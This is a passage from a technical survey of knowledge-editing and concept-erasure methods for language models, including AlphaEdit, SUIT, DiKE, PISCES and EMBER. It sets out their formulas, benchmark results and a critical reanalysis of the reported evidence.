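| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every score. The gap in successful edits is large only in Llama-3-8B, where MEMIT broke down. In GPT-J, MEMIT was already close to the maximum. The average improvement of 36.7% that the paper reports therefore depends heavily on the model. AlphaEdit also lost 8 to 22 points on neighbouring facts, so its edits changed many facts that should have stayed the same.

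Llama-3-8B kept its original performance on six tests of general ability, mostly of language understanding, through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other methods, its scores were approaching zero after 2,000. Adding the projector to three existing methods (MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT) improved their general-ability scores by an average of 42.7%. This is good evidence that the projection itself helps, since the rest of each method stayed the same. A reproducibility study and tests with longer edit sequences have since re-examined these results.

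Samples of free text show a limit of the scores. In one edit, Fang and colleagues changed the country of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. After MEMIT's edits, the model repeated the word "Romania" or produced fragments about the Mediterranean. After AlphaEdit's edits, it wrote fluently about Romania, but in one sample it named Bari, a city in Italy, as the capital.

GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, preserved more neighbouring facts than AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B (72.2% against 67.9%), but it succeeded on only 50.1% of paraphrases, compared with 94.2% for AlphaEdit.

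### New facts that overlap with protected ones

If the target's key lies close to the protected keys, Pk is short and AlphaEdit's edit is weak. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, measure this conflict by the largest cosine s, ignoring its sign, between the new key and any protected key. For a key of length one, they derive the part of the shift that is still missing after the edit:

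missing share = μ / (μ + 1 − s²)

Here μ is the weight of the penalty on large edits. With μ = 0.1, the value suggested for a single edit, 9% of the shift is missing at s = 0, 34% at s = 0.9, and all of it at s = 1.

This formula can underestimate the problem because it uses one protected key at a time. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular protected keys and the new key is an equal mixture of all of them. Its cosine with each is 0.1, so the formula predicts that about 9% of the shift will be missing. But the new key lies entirely in the space they span, so Pk is zero and the edit does nothing. Computing ‖Pk‖/‖k‖ directly avoids this error and takes one matrix multiplication.

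The score also measures overlap between keys, not whether the facts contradict each other. A protected fact about Watts Humphrey's birthplace would count as strongly conflicting with a new fact about his employer, although both can be true.

AlphaEdit+ makes three changes to AlphaEdit. First, it loosens the projector by adding discarded directions back to P one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, and stops when the next one barely improves the objective. In the three-dimensional example, this would add q back, which restores the plain edit and its leakage of 0.6δ.

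The objective has no term for the protected keys, so the search doesn't measure the damage it causes. Adding a direction never makes the best value of the objective worse, because the editor can leave that direction unused. Only the stopping threshold and the order of the search limit the damage. The search starts with the directions that protected keys use least.

Second, it reduces the protection of earlier edits whose keys overlap with the new ones. If s is the largest overlap between an earlier edit and the new keys, the earlier edit's squared error is multiplied by 1 − s. This helps when the new fact replaces the earlier one, such as when Humphrey changes jobs twice. But an earlier correction to his birthplace would have nearly the same key and lose its protection too.

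Third, AlphaEdit+ smooths the largest edits. For the 20% of facts that need the biggest shifts, it begins with a target halfway between the old value and the new one. It then moves the target towards the new value in up to ten steps and stops early if a validation score no longer improves.

To test these changes, Liu and colleagues built three datasets with strong overlap or large shifts. These are the results on the first, where the average overlap with protected keys is 0.79:

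| Model | Measure | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompts | 70.7% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Neighbours | 22.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-J | Edited prompts | 99.0% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-J | Neighbours | 27.1% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Edited prompts | 83.2% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Neighbours | 30.9% | 31.0% | 31.6% |

AlphaEdit+ made more successful edits without disturbing neighbouring facts. The results only partly support the explanation. Strong overlap should hurt MEMIT less than AlphaEdit because MEMIT has no hard constraint, but MEMIT was ahead only in GPT-J. PRUNE, an older method that limits how unevenly the edited matrix stretches its inputs, also beat AlphaEdit on edited prompts in GPT-2 XL (92.5%) and Llama-3-8B (91.2%).

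The separate effect of the looser projector is clearest in Llama-3-8B. Over all three datasets, removing this change lowered success on edited prompts from 97.0% to 93.8% but raised the score for neighbours from 30.2% to 32.6%. This trade-off is expected, but in the other two models removing the change slightly lowered the score for neighbours. Smoothing contributed more to successful edits in Llama-3-8B, where removing it lowered success to 90.5%. Smoothing also accounts for most of the extra computing time. On the dataset with the largest shifts, AlphaEdit+ took 483 seconds in GPT-2 XL, compared with 204 for AlphaEdit.

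### SUIT: restricting both the key and the value

AlphaEdit restricts ΔW after the editor has chosen the key k and the shift δ. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) restricts k and δ first, then inserts them into AlphaEdit's formula.

For the key, they separate what is specific to a subject from what many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. They collect the keys of 10,000 subjects and find the directions that carry the most of their total squared length. They take the strongest directions until these account for a chosen share of the total, 40% in Llama-3-8B and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. If the columns of U are these shared directions, the restricted key is

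k′ = k − UUᵀk

The layer still receives the whole key k when the model runs, but the edit hardly responds to the shared part. In Llama-3-8B, this part accounted for 0.4% of the edit's squared effect on edited prompts, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit. On neighbouring subjects, the figures were 2% and 81%. AlphaEdit's projector evidently kept these shared directions, either because its Wikipedia keys rarely have large components along them or because the cutoff was too high.

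A direction can be strong because all subjects share it or because subjects differ a lot along it. Park and colleagues checked this on 5,000 subjects from each of two other datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. On CounterFact, the part they kept varied 2.6 times as much between subjects as the part they removed, and on ZsRE it varied 4.5 times as much. The ratio would be about 1.5 if neither part contained anything constant across subjects, because the kept part has 60% of the squared length and the removed part has 40%. So the removed part contains more of what subjects have in common, but some of it is specific to individual subjects.

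For the value, SUIT learns two directions of length one for each edit. Raising the stream vector h along w₁ should favour the new answer, and lowering it along w₂ should suppress the old one. The edit swaps the two components:

δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂)w₂

If h has a component of 1 along w₁ and 3 along w₂, it ends up with 3 and 1. Gradient descent chooses w₁ and w₂ to minimise

−log p(new answer) + λ(w₁·w₂)²

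where the second term pushes them towards being perpendicular.

SUIT's restriction is looser than it looks, because it mainly limits how far an edit can move h. The formula simplifies to δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂), so each shift lies along a single direction, but gradient descent can set that direction freely. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the swap leaves the length of h unchanged, and a suitable pair can turn h into any other vector of that length.

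Another experiment also suggests that the two directions don't capture everything relevant. Park and colleagues split the ordinary shift δ into a part in the plane of w₁ and w₂, which had 24% of the squared length, and a remainder outside the plane. Adding only the part in the plane gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, and adding only the remainder gave it 0.59. The part in the plane had more effect for its size, but the remainder could also produce most of the effect.

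The main test uses 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, restricted to facts that the model knew beforehand. It is stricter than the usual one because the model has to produce the right answer, not just prefer it to one alternative. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
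| SUIT, restricted key only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SUIT, restricted value only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Nearly all the gain on neighbours comes from the restricted key. Used alone, this key lowers success on paraphrases by 11 points, which SUIT recovers by also restricting the value. SUIT also kept more neighbours than AlphaEdit in GPT-J (67.7% against 49.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (72.3% against 43.4%). When Park and colleagues scored the Llama edits by comparing probabilities, the gap between the two methods was much smaller (84.4% against 72.7%).

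SUIT's settings were chosen using the same kind of test as the reported results, which may favour it. This probably explains little of its advantage in GPT-J, where the score on neighbours stayed between 63.7% and 68.5% whether 10% or 90% of the total squared length was removed, or any share in between.

SUIT's advantage doesn't extend to preserving other facts about the edited subject. RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edit, measures this with its relation-specificity score, on which SUIT scored 0.50, AlphaEdit 0.60 and MEMIT 0.22. The test covered only 100 edits, so the gap between SUIT and AlphaEdit could be partly chance.

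There are also good reasons to expect no advantage here. Restricting the key can't separate two facts that share the same key. SUIT also drops the penalty on changing what the model predicts after "Chrome is a", and that penalty helps preserve other knowledge about the subject.

### DiKE: separating facts about the same subject

DiKE (Disentangling Knowledge Representations for LLM Editing) tries to split the vector for a subject into a part that carries the fact to be edited and a part that carries everything else. For example, if the edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer, the first part should hold the employer and the second should hold his birthplace and other details.

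Zhang and colleagues train a small network for this. It reads the stream vector hₛ at the subject's last token and a vector hᵣ from the end of the prompt, which indicates the relation in question. It outputs two vectors and recombines them:

related part: zᵣ = f(W₁hₛ + W₂hᵣ)

unrelated part: zᵤ = f(W₃hₛ + W₄hᵣ)

reconstruction: ĥₛ = W₅zᵣ + W₆zᵤ

Here f is a smooth nonlinear function, and W₁ to W₆ belong to the small network, not to the language model. The training has three aims. The first is to make the two parts differ while both stay informative about hₛ. The second is to make them useful to the language model, which should still name Humphrey's employer when zᵣ replaces hₛ, and still answer the other questions about him when zᵤ replaces it. The third is to make the reconstruction match the original vector.

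To edit the employer, DiKE leaves zᵤ alone and adjusts zᵣ by gradient descent until the recombined vector leads to the new answer. The difference between this vector and the old one gives the shift δ. DiKE then looks for the weight edit that minimises

‖ΔW k − δ‖² + ‖ΔW K₀‖² + ‖W₃ΔW k‖² + ‖W₃ΔW K₀‖²

The first two terms are MEMIT's. The other two penalise any change that the network would register in the unrelated part. The solution is MEMIT's edit with a filter in front:

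ΔW = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹ ΔW_MEMIT

AlphaEdit's projector multiplies Δ on the right and changes the read direction, while DiKE's filter multiplies it on the left and changes what the layer writes. DiKE's filter shrinks the written vector most along the directions that W₃ scales by the largest factor. For example, if W₃ triples the length of vectors along a direction, the filter keeps 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of the written vector's component along it. The filter keeps all of the component along directions that W₃ maps to zero.

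To get this simple solution, Zhang and colleagues leave out the function f. Without it, the relation's contribution W₄hᵣ is the same before and after the edit, so it cancels. The filter is therefore the same whether the editor is changing Humphrey's employer or his birthplace, and only the choice of δ depends on the relation. This fits their ablation study, where editing the original vector instead of zᵣ substantially reduced the preservation of other facts. Removing the penalties from which the filter is derived also reduced preservation, mainly for facts similar to the edited one.

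These are the scores for other facts about the edited subject on FINE-KED, their benchmark of 3,085 edits:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.8% | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.9% | 65.9% | 62.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT with three extra facts | 49.8% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| DiKE | 55.0% | 71.3% | 70.6% |

DiKE had the highest score in all three models, and its edits succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases. It still lost about 10 points in Llama-3-8B, compared with 15 for AlphaEdit. In the fourth row, Zhang and colleagues gave MEMIT three other facts about the subject and required δ to preserve them. In Llama-3-8B, where plain MEMIT scored 61.5%, this addition produced about half of DiKE's gain over plain MEMIT. It needs no trained network, but someone has to supply the facts for every edit.

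One test edit changed Oman's head of government to "Amsterdam". When prompted for Oman's capital, the model edited with DiKE output "Muscat", while the one edited with ROME output "Amsterdam". The model edited with AlphaEdit produced a multiple-choice list with Amsterdam as all five options, one of them misspelled.

The small network seems to generalise to facts outside its training data. When neither the subject nor the relation appeared in that data, DiKE scored 72.2% on the questions most similar to the edited fact, compared with 69.3% for AlphaEdit. But when only the relation was new, AlphaEdit was slightly ahead on moderately similar questions (62.2% against 60.0%).

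Training DiKE's network took 4.2 hours for Llama-3-8B. After that, an edit took about 11 seconds, compared with 8 for AlphaEdit. DiKE also needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, so it doesn't apply directly to longer or less structured text.

### When to prefer each method

| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, with no special concern about the subject's other facts | ROME or MEMIT | Damages other facts about the subject |
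| Many facts, and general abilities must survive | AlphaEdit | Weak edits when targets overlap with protected keys |
| Many facts, some of whose projected keys Pk are very short | AlphaEdit+ | Gives up some protection, and needs a validation set |
| Many facts, and similar subjects must stay unchanged | SUIT | May damage other facts about the subject |
| A few facts about subjects whose other facts matter | DiKE | Several hours of training for each model |

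AlphaEdit's projector helps when edits accumulate, but it seems to be of little use for a single edit. When Zhang and colleagues tested single edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT preserved slightly more neighbours than AlphaEdit and did slightly better on paraphrases (94.6% against 93.5%).

The choice between SUIT and DiKE depends on which facts must stay unchanged. Neither paper tests the other's method, and the two papers measure different things. Park and colleagues tested SUIT with 1,000 or more edits in sequence, while Zhang and colleagues tested DiKE mostly with single edits and small batches. Someone who wants to change many facts about well-known subjects would need to compare both methods on the same list of edits.

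The two methods could also be combined, since SUIT's main gain comes from restricting the key and DiKE's from restricting what the layer writes. One simple way would be to compute the edit with SUIT's key and then apply DiKE's filter on the left. Neither paper tries this. Each restriction weakens the edit somewhat, so the first step would be to check that the edited model still recalls the new facts.

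## Editing weights through sparse features

ROME, AlphaEdit and similar methods specify each change as a subject, a relation and a new answer. This works badly for erasing a whole concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that to remove the concept of uranium, an editor would have to list and edit every relation for which the model encodes a fact about it. If a layer has a sparse feature whose direction represents uranium, the editor can instead change the weights that write along that direction, without listing any facts.

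### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Researchers usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns from activations recorded at one place in the model, such as the MLP outputs of layer 10. From an activation x, it computes a list of feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the average of

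‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

over a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how many features are active or how strong they are, and λ sets how much this counts. (Some SAEs drop this term and keep only the k strongest features each time.) The dictionary typically has several times as many features as the space has dimensions, which leaves room for features in superposition.

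The loss has no term for meaning or for what later layers do with x. Many features match concepts people can name, but researchers have to check each one. A reconstruction can also be close to x and still lack something later layers use.

This matters because an editor can remove a feature in two ways. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) stands for sport, d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) stands for golf, and the constant is zero. The SAE describes the activation x = (2.2, 1.7) with strength 1 on d₁ and strength 2 on d₂. Its reconstruction is (2.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1).

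- Rebuilding x without golf gives (1, 0). This discards the error, which may contain information unrelated to golf.
- Subtracting golf's contribution from x gives (1, 0.1). This keeps the error, along with any trace of golf that the SAE missed.

Rebuilding changes a vector even if the editor leaves every feature alone, so the damage can grow with the number of vectors.

### Turning features into a weight edit

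PISCES, the erasure method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues published in 2025, applies SAEs to weights. Since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of W, the columns lie in the same space as the outputs from which the SAE learned. (A single column is not a typical output, though, so the SAE may reconstruct it less accurately.) The method has five steps:

1. Find the concept's features. Multiplying a direction d by the model's final output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest or lowest tokens suggest what the feature stands for. For the culture of Greece, Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept a feature whose top tokens were all forms of "Greek" and "Greece". They rejected one that mixed "Greece" with Italians, Spaniards and Egyptians.
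2. Apply the SAE to every column of W, which gives column i a score mᵢ for the feature.
3. Select the columns with mᵢ ≥ τM, where M is the highest score of any column and τ lies between 0 and 1.
4. In the selected columns, replace mᵢ with −μM. (The sign flips if the neuron's activation is usually negative on text about the concept, or if the feature suppresses the concept.)
5. Rebuild the selected columns from their features and put them back into W.

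The method rebuilds only the columns that score above the threshold τ, which limits reconstruction error. Finding features through the vocabulary is less reliable in early layers, whose outputs are further from the final prediction.

Take M = 4, τ = 0.5 and μ = 10. A column that scores 3 passes the threshold of 2, and its score becomes −40. A column that scores 1 stays as it was. Apart from the reconstruction error, the edit for one feature is

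ΔW = −d rᵀ, where rᵢ = mᵢ + μM for selected columns and 0 for the others

This is another rank-one matrix. It writes along −d whenever the selected neurons are active.

"Erasure" is a loose name for this edit. Setting μ to zero would remove the feature from the selected columns, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values from 4 to 50, so the edited layer pushes the residual stream away from the concept on any text that activates the selected neurons. They expect the edit to act only when the text invokes the concept, which is true only if those neurons rarely activate on other text.

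### Results for eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and guns, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM. RMU trains the model to produce random-looking internal vectors on text about the concept, and ELM trains a LoRA update. For each concept, they tried 100 settings of each method and chose one using separate validation questions. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score.

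| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar domains | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
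| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Gemma, PISCES and ELM erased about the same amount of the target, with a difference well within the margin of error, but PISCES did less damage to similar domains. On Llama, RMU performed nearly as well as PISCES except on the relearning test, where accuracy recovered to 93.2% for RMU and 65.4% for PISCES.

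Gemma edited with MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as Gemma edited with PISCES. But the MEMIT-edited model had lost most of its accuracy on similar domains and over 40% of its MMLU score, so some of its resistance may just come from general damage.

The edited models gave different kinds of wrong answers, which the table does not show. After PISCES erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model said Draco Malfoy's father was named Lionel instead of Lucius. After PISCES erased golf, the model was asked about the area of a golf course that contains the cup, and it described the pocket of a pool table. The models edited with RMU and ELM more often called the question a riddle or a joke. The efficacy score counts all of these as successes, but a user is more likely to believe a fluent wrong answer.

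### Concepts without a feature of their own

PISCES can only erase what the SAE has found. To measure this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each selected feature for alignment: 1 if it stood for the target concept, and 0 if it stood for something else, such as a broader topic. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Concept | Features | Average alignment | Target concept | Similar domains | Target after relearning |
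|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 5 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 78.5% | 31.8% |
| Golf | 9 | 1.00 | 3.8% | 85.3% | 76.9% |
| Culture of Greece | 8 | 1.00 | 27.2% | 88.3% | 68.1% |
| Gun | 17 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| Uranium | 7 | 0.00 | 36.8% | 91.8% | 42.1% |

The features chosen for uranium represented nuclear topics in general, and the model kept more than a third of its accuracy. Across all eleven concepts, the correlation between alignment and remaining accuracy was −0.72.

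That figure depends on uranium and pornography, the only two concepts with an alignment of zero and the two that PISCES erased least. Among the other nine, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.26. The data therefore support the conclusion that erasure works poorly when the SAE has no feature for the concept, but they don't show that alignment predicts success when it does have one. For instance, the Greek features were perfectly aligned, but the model still retained 27% of its accuracy.

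Editing concepts with more features also tended to leave the model with a lower MMLU score (a correlation of −0.64), which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to accumulated reconstruction error. Most of the correlation comes from one concept, guns, which had 17 features and left the model with 85% of its original MMLU score. Without guns, the correlation is only about −0.17.

### Hidden or deleted?

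A weight edit lasts without being reapplied, but the model may still retain the knowledge the edit was meant to remove. A retest of PISCES suggests that much of it remains. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, which shares two authors with the PISCES paper, tested eight of the concepts with open and multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

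| Model | Questions | No edit | RMU | PISCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Open | 62.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemma | Multiple choice | 74.2% | 43.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Open | 74.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama | Multiple choice | 86.2% | 25.2% | 51.5% |

After editing with PISCES, Gemma answered almost no open-ended questions correctly but kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions. RMU reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy to chance.

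The settings in this table were chosen on multiple-choice validation questions, which pushed PISCES towards stronger edits than in the original study. These stronger edits roughly halved its accuracy on open questions about similar domains, from 80.8% to 42.0% on Gemma. With settings chosen on open questions, this accuracy was 60.2%, but multiple-choice accuracy on the target rose to 66.8%. Making knowledge hard to recognise as well as to produce therefore causes more side effects than the original results suggest.

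This fits how PISCES changes what the selected neurons write but leaves the first MLP matrix alone, so the neurons still detect the concept. Its greater resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the concept was deleted either, because the edit replaces a feature with a negative value many times its natural size, and fine-tuning may need longer to undo a change that large.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the difference between hiding a feature and deleting it, using a network small enough to trace every feature. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues kept the compressed representation fixed and trained the network to stop reporting B, until its output for B was almost always zero. They then restored one number, the bias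 of that output, from a saved copy. Before the bias was restored, an input with B got a higher B score than an input without it 50.5% of the time, which is chance level. Afterward, it did so 81.5% of the time.

Deleting B's direction from the representation removed the signal but more than doubled the reconstruction error for A. The geometry is the same as in AlphaEdit's projection. If θ is the angle between A and B, removing B leaves A with sin θ of its length, which is zero when the two point in opposite directions. A linear edit that removes B and preserves A exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/sin θ.

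The experiment also shows a risk of setting features to negative values. If a language model stores another concept in the direction opposite to the target's, pushing along −d will write that concept. It is unclear how often this happens in real models.

When Samanta and colleagues let the whole network train, B faded even if they trained only the other 15 outputs, because B's signal interfered with those outputs. A linear probe then barely detected B (50.8%), but a more flexible probe still detected it (71.8%). So even a probe's failure to detect a feature is weak evidence that the feature was deleted. The study used a toy network whose features were known in advance, so it shows only what can happen in a language model.

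### Erasing a concept from the embeddings

Some of the remaining knowledge may lie outside the MLPs. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding of "Hogwarts" presumably contains information about Harry Potter before any layer has run. PISCES, RMU and similar methods leave embeddings unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* introduces EMBER, which edits them.

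EMBER collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, then writes each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions plus an error. Only 1% of the tokens may use any one direction, so each direction represents something that a small group has in common. EMBER keeps the directions that appear mainly in the concept's own tokens and that another language model judges to fit the concept. It then subtracts their contribution:

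new embedding = old embedding − δ × (contribution of the concept's directions)

Because the edit is a subtraction, it leaves the reconstruction error in place. A δ of 1 would remove exactly the estimated contribution, but larger values often erased more. The search covered values up to 200. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

The paper includes the kind of control that most editing studies lack, namely other edits to the same tokens. These are the accuracies on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 18 concepts:

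| Change to the embeddings | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Random noise | 62.2% | 76.9% |
| Average embedding of the vocabulary | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| EMBER | 49.4% | 45.8% |

So the choice of direction matters as well as the choice of tokens. Adding EMBER to other erasure methods also made them harder to reverse. On Llama, accuracy after relearning fell from 70% to 47% for RMU and from 76% to 52% for CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress the SAE features that respond to a concept. The lowest accuracy was 35%, for EMBER combined with SNMF, which edits small groups of neurons. These scores can't be compared directly with the 65.4% for PISCES, which was measured on open questions as a share of the original accuracy.

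EMBER doesn't use an SAE because SAEs did much worse here. An existing SAE for Gemma's residual stream had usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft, while EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Voldemort. SAEs trained on the embeddings covered more concepts but still erased far less than EMBER. A likely reason is that an SAE needs many varied examples, and a vocabulary has only one embedding per token.

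The embedding edit affects a token wherever it appears. After EMBER and SNMF together erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. But after they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, a request for a romantic film produced a repetitive loop. The same methods also caused incoherent answers without EMBER, mostly on words closely related to the concept, so the embedding edit isn't the only cause.

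EMBER's protection is also incomplete. It works on English tokens, so it leaves the concept's names in other languages untouched. It also edits only the input embeddings. In models such as Gemma, which normally use one matrix for both input and output, anyone with the weights could copy the intact output matrix over the edited input matrix.

### Using features as a filter or as a map

PISCES starts from a feature and builds an edit around it. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) instead tried starting from a finished weight change and keeping only the part that lies along relevant features. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 3,865 number theory problems and computed the task vector ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. They then used SAEs in two ways.

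When the SAE is used as a filter, it supplies directions d that respond to number theory. For each direction, the filter keeps only the part of ΔW that maps inputs along d to outputs along d.

Lei and colleagues used the SAE only to choose which layers to change. They divided each feature's average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects, and scored each layer by the highest ratio among its features. They added the whole task vector, multiplied by α = 0.8, to the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4.

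| Change to the weights | Share of norm kept | Number theory accuracy | Subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% | – |
| Unfiltered, all 34 layers | 100% | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Filtered, 14 layers | 2.1% | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Unfiltered, 14 layers | 100% | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

A dictionary 16 times larger raised the share kept to 3.5%, but the gain in number theory was smaller still.

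Lei and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to a mismatch between SAE directions, which describe activations, and task vectors, which describe changes in computation. This can't be the whole explanation, because PISCES also uses directions from activations to edit weights, and it works. The two methods use the directions differently. A useful change to a layer may make it write something about modular arithmetic in response to a mention of remainders. The filter discards such a change, even if both features are in its dictionary, because the change reads one direction and writes another. PISCES restricts only what the layer writes, and the neurons' activations still determine when it writes.

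The small share of the norm is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a change is spread evenly over 2,500 output dimensions, keeping any three of them preserves √(3/2500), or about 3.5%, of its norm. A comparison with random directions would show whether the SAE's directions are any worse.

The edits also differ in strength. The best filtered setting used α = 0.7 on a change that had already shrunk to 2.1% of its size, so it was about 50 times smaller than the unfiltered one. PISCES sets the strength of its edit separately, at many times the feature's natural value. The experiment therefore shows that this filter fails at this strength, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that SAEs should not be used to choose what to inject.

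The evidence for using SAEs to choose which layers to edit is mixed. Lei and colleagues report gains in standard errors, counting 1.96 or more as significant. Editing the 14 layers chosen by SAE score gained 3.4. Raising the score threshold to 4.5 left the top 11 layers, which gained only 0.7, although editing just seven of those 11 had gained 2.0. The top 11 should have done well if a high score identified the right layers. A block of middle layers chosen without the SAE gained 2.6. Lei and colleagues also did not test random sets of 14 layers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the SAE and how much from changing fewer layers.

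The 14-layer result was the best of more than 30 configurations in a single model. Its p-value for number theory was 0.0007. Multiplying by 30 to correct for the search gives 0.021, so the gain is probably real. It also persisted for α from 0.7 to 1.1. None of the other four improvements would remain significant after the same correction. Lei and colleagues found only marginal effects when they targeted counting and probability instead.

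### Are neurons enough?

SAEs take a lot of compute to train and introduce reconstruction error. Editing neurons directly avoids both problems, because each neuron already has its own column of W. The usual objection is that each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons and features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked another language model to predict when each neuron or feature would be active. In the smaller model, the predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.63 for residual-stream features and 0.18 for neurons. Removing the strongest feature lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing the strongest neuron. Reconstruction error could explain some of that difference, because removing a feature means replacing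 the activation with its reconstruction, and removing a neuron does not.

The editing method FeatureErase uses the SAE's decoder to find the neurons that make up a feature, then sets some of their output weights to zero, whereas the neuron-based method zeroes whole columns. The test used 1,500 invented private facts, such as a social security number, that had first been added to the model by fine-tuning.

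After FeatureErase, the smaller model failed on about 80% of the questions and the larger one on about 70%, compared with around 60% for the neuron method. On rephrased questions, the failure rate was about 70% or more with FeatureErase and 25% or less with the neuron method. FeatureErase also preserved 60% to 65% of unrelated answers, while the neuron method preserved about 20%.

These results favour features, but the neuron method is a weak baseline if it destroys 80% of unrelated knowledge. FeatureErase lost more than a third, which is also a lot. The SAEs came from the original models, which had not yet learned the private facts, so the SAEs are unlikely to have features specific to those facts. As written, the formula also uses each feature's index in the dictionary as the row of the weight to set to zero. That index is arbitrary, so it isn't clear which weights the method actually changes.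 Chen and colleagues did not test relearning.

More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They used gradients to trace which neurons cause a given behaviour, without training an SAE.

The two findings are compatible because a sparse set of neurons used for one task can also be used for others. A model might need only 50 neurons to answer a question about golf and use the same 50, in other combinations, for tax law and cookery. Identifying those neurons is enough to explain the golf answer, since the explanation concerns one prompt. But an edit that zeroes their columns would affect every text that activates them, so an editor needs to know what else they do before changing them.

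SNMF, the method combined with EMBER above, finds groups of neurons that are active together on text about the concept. It uses a few hundred sentences instead of a trained SAE. Each group contains about 1% of a layer's neurons. For each group, SNMF computes one direction that the neurons read and one that they write, then weakens both in the weights of those neurons only.

In the eight-concept retest, SNMF lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the target more than PISCES did, to 45.2% against 60.5% on Gemma and 38.2% against 51.5% on Llama. PISCES did better on open questions about the target, with 6.5% against SNMF's 18.2% on Gemma and 5.3% against 10.0% on Llama. On open questions about similar domains, the two did about equal damage on Gemma, and SNMF did somewhat less on Llama. SNMF's advantage may come from also editing the read side, which PISCES leaves alone. In separate trials, editing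 only the read side erased more than editing only the write side.

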